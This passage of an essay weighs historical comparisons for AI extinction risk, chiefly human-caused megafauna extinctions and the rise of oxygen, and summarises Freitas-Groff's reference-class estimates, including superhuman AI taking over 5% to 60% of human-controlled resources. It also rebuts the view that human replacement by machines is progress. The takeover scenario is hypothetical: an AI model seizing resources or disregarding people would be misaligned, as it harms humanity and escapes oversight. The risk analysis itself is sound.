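Some writers compare AI with the spread of humans rather than cyanobacteria. Many large animals disappeared soon after people reached new continents. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human arrival explains the losses better than disease or climate change. It points out that American animals had already survived many similar climate changes without major losses.

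This comparison has several advantages. Humans are intelligent and spread quickly by geological standards. Many of their victims were large, slow-breeding animals, which resemble people more than microbes do. These animals also left bones, so researchers can estimate how many species died out.

But the numbers still depend on what we compare AI with. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looks for past events that could provide a starting estimate of the risk from superhuman AI. One group of events is the arrival of species that were much more capable than those already present. These are some of his estimates:

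| What he measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of large-animal species lost soon after humans arrived | 50% |
| The same loss averaged over eight living great ape species | 6% |
| The same loss averaged over 450 primate species | 0.1% |
| Added chance that a bird species dies out when people introduce a mammal predator | 0.6% |

The first three results use the same extinctions. Freitas-Groff divides them among apes or primates because, as far as he knows, humans are the only species in either group to have caused extinctions. The first result is the natural one to use if human intelligence makes the comparison relevant, but the estimate falls sharply if other apes also count as newly intelligent species.

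His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on the comparison group. He describes the work as rough and presents the figures as a starting point. He also discusses the complaint that this method leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side chooses the group that supports its view. He replies that some groups are more credible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on.

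A particular species' chance of dying out can differ from the share of all species lost. People live on every continent and can eat many foods, which should make them harder to eliminate than most large animals. But the species lost were mainly animals that competed with humans, and people would compete with machines for land and energy.

The fourth test, whether the harm was a by-product, is more of a problem. Hunters meant to kill individual animals, even if they didn't mean to wipe out the species. Clearing forests or accidentally bringing rats to an island is closer to by-product harm, although the rats eat birds and eggs. Freitas-Groff treats all of these as cases of a species expanding without regard for its neighbours. That is reasonable for estimating the overall risk from AI, but too broad for estimating the risk from waste alone. He mentions cyanobacteria and burrowing worms as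 possible causes of mass extinction, but limits his estimates to animals.

He gives higher estimates for loss of control than for extinction. Depending on the comparison, superhuman AI would, by his estimate, take over 5% to 60% of the resources people now control. The history of wildlife fits this pattern, since many species have lost most of their land to humans without dying out.

Some animals survived the spread of humans. Large animals in Africa, which evolved alongside humans, suffered fewer extinctions than those elsewhere. The forum post suggests that people might similarly adapt to AI as it develops, but African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt, and people may have only decades. The post also gives the example of dogs, which did well by forming a partnership with people. A partnership with machines would again depend on the machines needing or valuing something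 that people offer.

### Was the rise of oxygen progress?

The rise of oxygen can also look beneficial. It let organisms get far more energy from their food, and animals eventually evolved. Porter noted that some effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, might agree with Ellen that machines will replace people, and might regard this as the next step in evolution.

The oxygen case gives this view only limited support. The oldest known communities of large, complex organisms appeared about 1.8 billion years after oxygen began to rise. Oxygen made animals possible but didn't guarantee them, and much else had to happen first. One case also can't show that something better usually follows when a new population displaces an old one. And people are likely to notice the benefits more than the losses, because they descend from organisms that used the oxygen.

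Even if every such change had led to more complex life, that wouldn't show that people should welcome their own replacement. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not the result is good. Someone who values the machines' future would need to argue that the machines' lives would be worth having, perhaps because they could be conscious and happy, and that this could justify the loss of humanity. The history of oxygen is not evidence for or against either claim. Microbes almost certainly feel nothing, whereas people have lives they want to continue, so a person can consistently be glad that oxygen rose and want to prevent human extinction.
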